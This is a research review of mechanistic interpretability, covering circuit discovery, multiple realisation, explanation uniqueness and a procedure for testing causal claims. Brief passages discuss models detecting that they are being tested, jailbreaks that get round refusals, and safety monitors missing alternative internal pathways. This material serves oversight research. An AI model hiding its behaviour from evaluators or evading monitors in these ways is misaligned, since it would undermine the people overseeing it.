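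This study comes closest to the form of multiple realisation in which several parts are active at once on the same input and each contributes a share. It shows that several different interventions can produce the same wrong answer, which is not evidence that the model has several complete ways of reaching the right one.

These numbers may not hold for larger models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They also found that models recall facts through several paths, whose neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The number of neurons involved also grows with model size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons Gemma 3 models must keep on each token to predict text almost as well as they do with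 all of them. The number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even testing every subset of a group of 12 or 18 neurons therefore leaves out nearly all the neurons that might provide an alternative.

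## Do different circuits for one task compute different things?

Two circuits can share few edges and still do the same thing in the same way. When searches for one task return different circuits, the model may use several mechanisms, or it may use one mechanism that each search captures with different edges. The circuits may also differ because the analysts chose different metrics, ablations or circuit sizes. Studies from 2026 offer evidence for all three explanations.

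### One copying task, 75 circuits

The main experiment in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the task the same and varied only the frequency of the words. Each prompt contained five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model had to predict the sixth word next. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, or from a control mixture that followed natural frequencies. For each of the five conditions, the researchers ran ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, on three fresh sets of prompts. Doing this for five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

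The circuits looked specialised. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words had more edges. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same frequency band had 38.5% of their combined edges in common, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. Circuits for the rarer words scored 92% on common words in this model, but circuits for common words scored only 72% on the rarer ones.

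To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges shared by every condition's circuit and added edges found in only one condition. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the condition they came from and by 73 points on the others, so edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common words. Only 1–2% of these single-condition edges appeared in all three searches for their own condition. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

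The researchers also swapped residual-stream states between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, at least 94% of swaps made the model give the source prompt's answer, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. The swaps show that the model stores the answer in the same format for rare and common words. But they worked best in the later layers, where the state may already contain the answer, so the model could still have computed it in different ways.

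The bands did differ in timing. The full models reached their final prediction later for low-frequency words (78–90% of the way through the layers) than for high-frequency ones (61–72%). The researchers treat this as a difference in how one mechanism runs.

### Could the test have missed a second mechanism?

The result depends on testing only the edges that the search selected. Most circuit studies use the looser source-level test, which keeps every edge leaving a selected component. Under that test, two circuits whose edges start from the same components are identical, so they must perform equally well. For the edges common to all five conditions, the inflation in accuracy grew from 22 points in the smallest Pythia model to 85 in the largest.

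As a positive control, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads impaired only the copying, and ablating MLPs impaired only the memorised answers. The procedure detected this difference in all six. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule, and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

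This shows that the procedure can detect a stark difference between mechanisms, but it could miss subtler ones. For the transfer test to have an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own band, the advantage had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC keeps or removes each edge at all token positions at once, so two bands that use the same edge at different positions would look alike. These circuits also can't show which features inside a component the model uses.

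The circuits did have a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own bands. The researchers attribute it to resample ablation because it vanished when they set activations to zero. But zeroing reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for an advantage. Under mean ablation, the advantage was 5 to 7 points in the three largest models, though it varied too much to be statistically significant. Some specialisation therefore remains possible.

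A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave a similar overall result. Edges specific to one band helped other bands 94–99% as much as they helped their own. The researchers conclude that ACDC is unstable and that many subgraphs can perform one computation. They do not claim that the intact models have several independent pathways, because they did not test this by ablating several circuits.

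### Seven choices made by the analyst

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examines differences between analysts instead of between inputs. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that includes the system's "general logic". Mahale argues that a circuit is useful evidence for such a filing only if a second competent analyst, studying the same system with the same tool, would file something compatible.

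Mahale used the IOI task in GPT-2 small as the test case and varied seven choices: the search objective, the ablation method, the source of corrupted activations, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt format and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published software. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. For 8,279 of these, no circuit met the rule for choosing circuit size.

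A fixed program turned each of the remaining 7,561 circuits into a short statement. The main version named the part of the network that dominated the circuit (early, middle or late layers) and how large the circuit was (sparse, moderate or distributed). If $n_c$ of the $N$ circuits produce statement $c$, the share of pairs that disagree is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The result was 73.2%. The most common statement was that the behaviour came from a distributed circuit in early layers (41.1% of circuits). The second most common was that it came from a sparse circuit in late layers (28.5%).

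Mahale says these two statements contradict each other, but they mostly describe circuits of very different sizes. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges (15% or 31% of the network's edges) produced the same statement, which must be the "early layers" one because no other statement was common enough. A third of all the circuits had only 10 edges. A circuit that small could consist of the last few steps of a process that begins much earlier, in which case both statements would be partly right. The comparisons between circuits of the same size are therefore more informative.

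| What Mahale compared | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Full statement, all circuits | 73.2% |
| Full statement, same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Layers only, all circuits | 57.3% |
| Layers only, circuits of equal size | 27.1% |
| Layers only, random circuits of equal size | 38.2% |

Discovered circuits agree more than random ones of the same size, so they carry some information about the network. But the 27.1% figure includes the very large circuits, which never disagree. At any given size up to 2,000 edges, 34% to 58% of circuit pairs gave different full statements.

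Mahale proposes a rule for regulators under which the provider declares all the defensible ways of doing the analysis, publishes the program that turns circuits into statements, and reports how often the most common statement occurs. At a tolerance of $\alpha$, that share must be at least $1-\alpha$. Here it was 41.1%, far below the 80% required at the loosest tolerance Mahale considered.

Analyses can pass this test by agreeing on an uninformative statement. If a regulator had required circuits of 10,000 edges, every analysis would have agreed, but random circuits of that size also all produce the same statement, because they touch every component in the network. The rule is better suited to rejecting unstable evidence than to approving stable evidence. Mahale's measurements cover only one model and one task, though a replication on Pythia-160M is planned.

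### Do the two studies conflict?

One could object that Mahale's circuits are merely different samples of one mechanism, as the copying study found. Mahale replies that such circuits should get the same sentences right. On average, two circuits agreed on 60.3% of sentences about whether the answer was correct, which is almost exactly what chance would produce. Mahale measures this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

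$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.015 overall and at most 0.047 at any circuit size. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

This shows that one circuit cannot replace another for predicting which sentences the model will get right, but it is weaker evidence that the circuits use different mechanisms. Suppose two circuits implement the same mechanism, each gets 90% of sentences right, and their errors come from unrelated disturbances in the replacement activations. They will both be right or both be wrong on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of sentences, which gives a kappa of zero. Many of Mahale's circuits also barely performed the task. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%, and a circuit that fails half the time is a poor candidate for any mechanism.

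The copying study might not pass Mahale's test either. In its four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts, which the researchers take as evidence that the circuits behave alike. But circuits in these models averaged 88–96% accuracy on their own conditions, and circuits that accurate would agree on about 79–92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. These ranges are too coarse to calculate kappa from, but they show no clear sign that the circuits fail on the same prompts.

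The two studies therefore do not contradict each other. One varied the inputs under a single method and tested whether a circuit from one condition works in another. Mahale varied the method on a single task and tested whether the circuits yield the same statement and the same errors. Circuits can pass the first test and fail the second. A direct comparison would require calculating kappa for the 75 copying circuits and testing which of Mahale's more accurate circuits still work under one another's settings.

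### Circuits that recur and circuits that belong to one task

A core that appears in every circuit for a task might also appear in the circuits for every other task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) distinguish consistency (the same parts recur across examples of a task) from specificity (removing those parts harms performance on that task more than on others). They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of its examples.

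The table gives their results with EAP-IG, which estimates effects from averaged gradients. The extra harm is the drop in a task's accuracy when they removed its own circuit, minus the average drop when they removed another task's circuit.

| Unit | Share of an example's circuit found in the task circuit (median) | Extra harm to the circuit's own task |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
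| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were therefore consistent but hardly specific, and circuits made of neurons were more specific but less consistent. Li and Subramani suggest that whole MLP blocks perform computations that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Features from sparse autoencoders, which they checked in only one model, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

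In Li and Subramani's experiments, the choice of attribution method affected circuits more than the task did. Circuits found by two methods for the same task overlapped by 23% on average, while those found by EAP-IG for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Overlap is thus a poor guide to whether two circuits share a mechanism.

Some of the shared core in the copying study was probably general machinery too, but the core also contained parts suited to copying. In the largest Pythia model, for example, it included all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the word the model has to copy. Heads that mostly attend to the start of the text, and contribute nothing to copying, were underrepresented in the core.

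### One circuit can contain several mechanisms

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat several mechanisms as one. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, began by making this mistake deliberately. They mixed addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which a model reads what each box contains and then names the contents of one box. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on a scale where 0 means no better than ablating everything and 1 matches the full model. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

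Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both the addition circuit and the entity-binding circuit, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. High faithfulness therefore does not show that a circuit contains a single mechanism.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the subject matter or the complexity, for example by adding a third person to an IOI sentence. In three models, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for naming the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

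The seven pairs in which transfer failed in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one variant may need everything the other needs and something more. Rai and colleagues resampled the test prompts to allow for noise, but this does not show how much two circuits for the same variant would differ. The copying study found that repeated searches can return circuits with very different edges, although those circuits still transferred almost perfectly. Repeating the search for each variant would show whether the same is true here.

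Rai and colleagues tried to separate mechanisms without knowing the variants in advance. They grouped examples by which edges had high attribution scores, then found a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs, the grouping largely separated the variants, and in four of them the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. Random grouping produced circuits that differed in this way in two of the seven. For pairs with one-way or two-way transfer, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms.

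These results are compatible with those of the copying study. A model may copy rare and common words in the same way and still use different methods to find objects at different positions in a list.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The same question arises when different networks learn one task. The standard example is modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing $a + b$ by $n$, as when adding hours on a clock with $n$ positions. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues reported that small transformers learn this task by different algorithms depending on their attention mechanism. This result became a prominent counterexample to the idea that similar networks learn similar solutions.

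On both accounts, the network places each number on a circle. Write $\theta_a = 2\pi f a/n$ for the angle of $a$, where the frequency $f$ sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. A Clock network adds the angles and obtains the point at $\theta_a + \theta_b$. A Pizza network adds the two points as vectors, which gives

$$2\cos\!\Big(\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\ \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\Big)$$

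On a 12-hour clock with $f = 1$, the numbers 3 and 5 lie at 90° and 150°. The Clock method gives 240°, which is 8 o'clock. The Pizza method gives a vector at 120°, half the required angle, and later parts of the network must work out the answer from it. The vector's length depends on the difference between the numbers. For 3 and 9, which lie opposite each other, the length is zero and the network needs another frequency to find the answer. A Pizza network's activity should therefore depend on $a - b$, while a Clock network's should not.

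Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, tested this and found the supposed signature of the Pizza in both kinds of network. They analysed 703 trained networks as well as two of the original models from the 2023 study. Their method was to study all the neurons with the same frequency together instead of one by one. Before its nonlinear step, a neuron in the first MLP layer computes approximately

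$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R)$$

If the shifts $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are equal in every neuron, the group carries only two numbers, the coordinates of the Pizza's vector sum, and its possible states fill a disc. If the shifts are independent, the group carries four numbers, and its states lie on a torus, the surface of a ring. Both kinds of transformer formed discs. The paper concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally at this stage of the network.

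Networks that received the two numbers side by side, without attention, learned the torus instead of the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count the two as one family of solutions because adding the torus's coordinates gives the disc. But this addition loses information, since only the torus keeps $a$ and $b$ separate. Whether the two kinds of network share a mechanism therefore depends on how much detail a mechanism includes.

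### One abstract algorithm

An earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), reached a unified account by describing the networks more abstractly. It starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5.

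They propose that networks do something similar with approximate groups. Neurons of one frequency support the right answer together with others that lie near it on that frequency's circle. Neurons of another frequency support a different set of neighbours. With $m$ frequencies $f_1, \dots, f_m$, the score for a possible answer $k$ is roughly

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi f_j\,(k-a-b)}{n}\Big)$$

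Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, while a wrong answer that scores well on one frequency usually scores badly on others.

This description makes predictions that could have failed, even though it is so abstract that it might fit any network that solves the task. It predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with $n$, and McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in both kinds of transformer and in MLPs. When $n$ was 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that divide it into exact groups, as the theorem does. In most training settings, replacing neurons with fitted sine waves also left accuracy unchanged.

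The earlier paper resolves the counterexample by allowing that Clock and Pizza circuits are different realisers of one abstract algorithm, and the later one by finding no such difference between the trained transformers. This history is a reason to be cautious about inferring multiple realisation from descriptions of individual neurons, but it covers only a small mathematical task. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that their account extends to other operations of the same mathematical kind, but they did not test the cases between the simplest and the most complex.

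### Comparing networks without interpreting them

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to decide whether two networks share an interpretation before anyone knows what that interpretation is. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The method creates variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. It then tests whether a network's representations are closer to those of its own variants or to those of the other network, measuring closeness by how well a linear transformation converts one set of representations into the other and back.

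They repeat this for $r$ rounds, with one comparison for each network, and count the number of times $s$ that a network is closer to its own variant. The score, called congruity, is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{r} - 1\right|$$

If each network is always closer to its own variant, $s = 2r$ and the score is 0. If the other network is closer half the time, $s = r$ and the score is 1.

The researchers calibrated the method on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, building 100 transformers for each algorithm. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. Congruity can therefore reflect how similar two algorithms are.

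On the IOI task, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This matches earlier work by other researchers, who found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. But the families also differ in other ways, such as their training data, which could also affect their representations. The method also requires a circuit for each pretrained model to determine which components can be safely altered, so uncertainty about which circuit is right makes its results uncertain too.

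Researchers must still decide which differences count. A linear map turns the torus from modular addition into the disc, but no linear map does the reverse. A measure that requires conversion in both directions would probably separate networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues place in one family.

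## Does a mechanistic explanation have to be unique?

Two explanations of the same behaviour can both be true. For example, one may identify which attention heads carry a name to the output, and the other which algorithm those heads follow. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Most of the thousands of explanations they found for a small XOR network are incompatible in this sense.

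Some researchers trace the expectation of a single explanation partly to people's preference for one coherent account and their discomfort with ambiguity. That preference doesn't show that an explanation has to be unique, and researchers disagree about whether it must be, and in what sense.

### Is it enough to predict and control?

Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps people predict a network's behaviour, control it or make decisions about it. For example, an engineer who wants a model to stop confusing two names needs an intervention that works. A second, quite different intervention that also worked would give the engineer another option without contradicting the first.

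Méloux and colleagues think this resolves the dispute over subspace patching in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues wanted to know which pathway the model normally uses. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the directions they find still allow prediction and control. But even a pragmatist has little reason to accept the disputed MLP direction, since patching it rarely made the model output the predicted wrong name.

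Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had turned away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and adopted the pragmatic view as its research strategy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes working directly on problems that need solving if artificial general intelligence is to go well. The team measures progress on proxy tasks, tests available now that stand in for the eventual goal.

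In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. To learn how a model behaves without this ability, researchers need an intervention that removes it, and it matters little whether a different intervention would also remove it.

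The main objection is that we can't tell from success on the tested inputs when an intervention will stop working. An intervention might remove a model's awareness of one style of test and leave its awareness of another intact. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite edits to a model's factual knowledge that fail when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data.

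In the addition network, for example, a researcher who made a thousand successful swaps on badly chosen pairs of inputs would still not know whether location $L$ holds $x + y$ or $y + z$, and so could not predict the results of swaps on other pairs.

A pragmatist can reply that the remedy is more varied proxy tasks. Joshi and colleagues accept that such testing helps, and that a method that merely works may be good enough for exploration. They think their approach can also identify in advance which input changes will make a method fail, but they acknowledge that they still need to demonstrate this.

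### Unique up to a class of equivalents

Joshi and colleagues do not require a single true explanation. They ask researchers to state which explanations they cannot distinguish with their evidence, and call this set an equivalence class. Researchers should also specify the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer their question, and the interventions they are using to estimate it. The estimand is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every explanation within a class and different values for different classes. Researchers can then identify the right class by measuring the estimand, but they cannot tell which explanation within that class is right.

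The classes depend on the available tests. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet can distinguish them. Likewise, the two readings of neurons P and Q in the XOR network belong to one class for a researcher who observes only ordinary runs, but not for one who can swap activations.

Joshi and colleagues match questions with evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question. They illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests. In the table, $h$ is the activation at some layer, $y$ records whether the model refuses, and $do(h := \tilde{h})$ means overwriting $h$ with a chosen value $\tilde{h}$. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's refusals.

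| Kind of question | Example | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does $h$ predict refusal, so that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$? | An observer can decode refusal from this layer | Whether the layer computes or represents refusal |
| Intervention | Does $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ differ from $p(y)$? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether the change works on new jailbreaks |
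| Counterfactual | On one successful jailbreak, what change to $h$ would have made the model refuse? | That change would have worked on that run | Whether it would work on other inputs |

The average effect of an intervention does not determine its effect on a particular prompt. Suppose overwriting $h$ raises the number of refusals from 20 to 60 out of 100 prompts. The model may have switched from complying to refusing on 40 prompts, or it may have switched to refusing on 50 and to complying on 10.

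Some counterfactual questions are easier to answer about neural networks than about people, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, while a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. But the researcher still has to decide what else should stay fixed. In GPT-2 small, for example, ablating the Name Mover Heads did more damage when the experimenters also prevented the backup heads from responding. So the question of what the output would have been without the Name Movers has at least two answers. Joshi and colleagues leave open when activation patching gives the answer that a counterfactual question calls for.

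They add that researchers must rule out the alternatives within a defined class of mechanisms before calling a circuit "the" mechanism. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

How narrow a class has to be depends on its use. To sort inputs into two categories, a researcher can accept any coordinates in which a flat boundary still separates the categories. Steering a model may require isolating the subspace that carries one concept, and editing its knowledge may require isolating individual elements.

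The strongest objection is that narrowing the class takes assumptions that may be false of trained models. Suppose a method describes a recording by two numbers, 2 for speech and 1 for music. One can replace them with their sum and difference, 3 and 1, and lose no information. More generally, if $r$ turns an activation $x$ into such a description and $q$ turns the description back into an activation, then for any reversible map $a$,

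$$\lVert x - q(r(x)) \rVert^2 = \lVert x - (q \circ a)(a^{-1} \circ r)(x) \rVert^2$$

The two descriptions reconstruct the activation equally well, so a low reconstruction error is no reason to prefer the one that separates speech from music. Sparse autoencoders are also trained to describe activations with few active features, but Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse descriptions can still score about equally well.

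Mathematicians can prove that a method will find the intended concepts if, for example, the data vary in suitable ways. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method cannot separate them. Such proofs may need strong constraints, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that these are realistic. Joshi and colleagues agree that the practical question is whether the assumptions hold when people use the method. Stating an assumption tells researchers what to check, but the proof is of little use if they have no way to check that assumption.

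Explanations are also subject to ordinary statistical uncertainty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating an explanation as an estimate with a stated margin of uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found apparent brain responses because they did not correct for the large number of comparisons. More data of the same kind reduces sampling uncertainty, but only a new kind of test or a further assumption can separate hypotheses in the same equivalence class.

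### What do the realisers have in common?

Even if many circuits can perform a function, there may be one correct explanation of what they all do. Jerry Fodor defended this kind of explanation in *Special Sciences* (1974), arguing that sciences such as psychology and economics need not reduce to physics. For example, money can be dollars, cheques or shell beads, which have little in common physically, so an economic law about money would not correspond to any single physical law.

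Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, illustrates the argument with the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. That claim holds whichever of several carcinogens a cigarette contains. A list of chemicals and their effects would leave out what all the cases share.

The philosopher Elliott Sober objected in 1999 that it is the chemicals that cause the cancer. He thought extra detail about them may be more than someone wants to hear, but never makes an explanation worse. Ross replies that Sober considers only single cases. A particular chemical can explain why one smoker developed cancer. But if we want to explain why smoking generally leads to cancer, a cause that gives control over more of the cases is objectively better, and that may be smoking itself. Ross does not conclude that abstract explanations are always better, because the relevant causes may lie at any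 level.

This distinction also applies to ablation. Suppose a model names the indirect object through circuit A on 60% of sentences and through circuit B on the rest. Ablating A can help explain the model's answer on a sentence that A handles, but an explanation of the model's general ability based on A covers at most 60% of cases. If both circuits find the name that occurs only once and copy it, a description of that shared method covers every case.

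But the shared description may explain very little. If B instead eliminates the subject of the last clause, A and B may share only the fact that they name the indirect object, which restates the behaviour. McCracken and colleagues' account of modular addition is a more useful abstract explanation. It covers networks that differ in detail, yet it correctly predicted how slowly the number of frequencies grows with the size of the problem.

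### Do findings about one circuit carry over to another?

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), Jaegwon Kim used multiple realisation to argue against Fodor's conclusion. His example is jade, a name that covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If geologists confirmed on a huge number of samples that jade is green, then discovered that every sample was jadeite, they would have excellent evidence about jadeite and none about nephrite. Kim argues that the more the realisers differ, the less reason we have to expect general laws about them all, so if pain has very different physical bases in different species, findings about pain in one species need not apply to another.

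An ablation result from one circuit may not hold for another that does the same task, just as a finding about jadeite may not hold for nephrite, the other mineral called jade. Suppose ablating a head in circuit A makes the model choose the repeated name. Ablating the same head may have no effect on sentences that circuit B handles, and damage to B may produce a different error. With either circuit, the model will not give the right name if that name never reaches the output, but we can know this without an ablation.

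Training also gives us less reason to generalise across realisers about ablations than about ordinary behaviour. It favours circuits that predict the training text well, so we can expect different realisers to agree on similar text. But unless it includes dropout or something like it, training does not directly favour circuits that respond in the same way when a part is removed.

Kim's argument gives a reason to repeat an experiment on other realisers, but it doesn't prove that the result will differ. In the copying study with 75 circuits, for example, edges found on rare words also worked on common ones, though only testing could show this.

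### Which differences count?

Kim's worry applies only where the realisers are of different kinds, and some philosophers think such cases are rarer than they seem. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro count physically different things that share a function as multiple realisations only if the physical difference affects how each performs that function. The difference also must not merely correspond to a difference in what they do or how well they do it.

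In Shapiro's example, two corkscrews of the same design, one steel and one aluminium, are not a case of multiple realisation in this sense, because the metal makes no difference to how they remove a cork. Corkscrews that work by different mechanisms are a better candidate.

By this standard, many neural network cases are doubtful. The three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small all attend to the right name and copy it, so they resemble corkscrews of the same design. Circuits that share few edges may differ only in edges that have little effect, and circuits with very different accuracy may not be performing quite the same function. The disc and the torus in modular addition are a stronger case, because a network that keeps the two numbers separate can process them differently from one that keeps only their sum.

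The strict definition suits a researcher who wants to generalise from a successful ablation, because realisers that work differently could make the generalisation false. It is too narrow for explaining why an ablation had no effect, since exact copies of the ablated component can also cause that result.

### Can one realiser teach us about the others?

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that a function's realisers can be worth studying even if the function does not depend on any particular one. They accept that multiple realisation, together with some plausible premises, prevents us from identifying a mental state with one type of brain state, but they deny that psychologists can therefore ignore the brain or artificial neural networks.

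McGrath and Russin use chess to explain why. People can play with wooden pieces, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand, so no physical property makes something a pawn. Someone who already knows the rules can ignore what the pieces are made of. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game with a wooden set can notice that all the pieces in the front row look alike, which suggests that they move alike. This clue is useful even though the coconuts might not offer it.

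Interpretability researchers are like the observer, because nobody wrote down the algorithm a trained network follows. Ablating one circuit can suggest a hypothesis about the shared function, which a researcher can then test on other circuits. Such clues still have some value despite Kim's objection, though they can mislead. For example, if the bishops in a chess set looked like pawns, the observer would at first expect them to move like pawns.

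### Does multiple realisation limit the whole programme?

A more pessimistic argument is that multiple realisation undermines the causal-mechanistic approach itself, which assumes that researchers can divide a network into causal parts and use them to explain its behaviour precisely. But optimisation can reshape a network's internal activations in many ways without changing its behaviour, and networks can partly compensate for the loss of a layer. Understanding one pattern of activity or one pathway may therefore not help much in predicting what the network will do when it uses another. This would be a particular problem for safety monitoring, since a monitor designed to detect one way of producing a behaviour could miss the others.

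The best reply is that researchers can map the redundancy too. Much of the evidence for redundancy comes from causal experiments, such as the ablations that revealed the backup heads in GPT-2 small. The straight-line responses that Ahmad and colleagues found also suggest that a network can be both flexible and predictable.

But such maps are far from complete. Researchers still find it hard to predict which components will compensate, and the response can be spread over dozens of heads. These practical difficulties make it hard to guarantee that a map covers every realiser a network could use, especially under untested conditions, but they do not show that mechanistic explanation is impossible.

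Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from seeking complete explanations. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team historically focused on "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks by dividing them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to describing models at different levels of abstraction and to work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which may make their outputs less useful for detecting problems. Another is the growing need to investigate cases in which models have behaved badly.

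These reasons are about urgency and do not depend on whether mechanistic explanations are unique. Not all researchers share the change of outlook. Cammarata wrote two months earlier that the prospects for mechanistic interpretability may be far better than he had feared.

Multiple realisation also affects the two kinds of safety work differently. Researchers investigating a past incident need to know which realiser produced the behaviour, and other realisers matter mainly because they can distort test results. Those monitoring future behaviour also have to allow for realisers that have not yet appeared.

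## How should a claim be tested when several realisers are possible?

No single test can rule out every alternative to a claimed representation. But ablation, patching and circuit searches fail in different ways, so a researcher can use each to catch mistakes the others would miss.

The two rules for the IOI task are an example. A researcher might claim that a certain state in GPT-2 small encodes which name occurs twice. The nearest rival claim is that the state encodes the subject of the last clause. In the original sentences, the name that occurs twice is always that subject.

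### The procedure

1. Write the claim and its nearest rival as predictions about particular swaps. This guards against claims that almost any effect would confirm, such as "this state matters for the answer".
2. Choose inputs on which the predictions differ, because otherwise every successful swap will support both. In "When Mary and John went to the store and Mary paid, Alice gave a drink to", Mary is the repeated name but Alice is the subject of the last clause. If the source has "John paid" instead, the claim predicts that the swap will turn a preference for "John" into a preference for "Mary". The rival predicts no change.
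3. Match the base and the source in everything except the claimed content. This guards against mistaking general damage for lost information, as with the neurons that seemed to hold capital cities until the experimenter gave them activations from other questions. The two sentences above differ in one word. As a further control, a source with "Carol" in place of "Alice" should leave the preference between John and Mary alone.
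4. Run both noising and denoising. Noising one part at a time misses parts that duplicate each other, and denoising one at a time misses parts that only work together.
5. Intervene on sets of parts. A standby that is inactive in both runs escapes every single-part test, so the researcher has to remove the main component and then measure the others again.
6. Search deliberately for a second circuit, for instance with a penalty on reusing the first one's edges. This guards against treating the first circuit found as the only one. If a second turns up, check whether its distinctive edges also help on the first circuit's inputs, since both may be samples of one mechanism.
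7. Test the predictions on new kinds of input, including some on which the claim implies that the model will fail. This guards against an explanation that fits only the examples used to find it.
8. Repeat the whole analysis, including any search, on a null model such as the same network with random weights. This guards against crediting the network with structure that the search supplied.
9. Report every explanation still standing, and the tests that could not separate them. This guards against presenting a favourite as *the* mechanism.

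The first four steps are cheap and can refute a claim outright. Testing sets of parts is where the cost gets out of hand.

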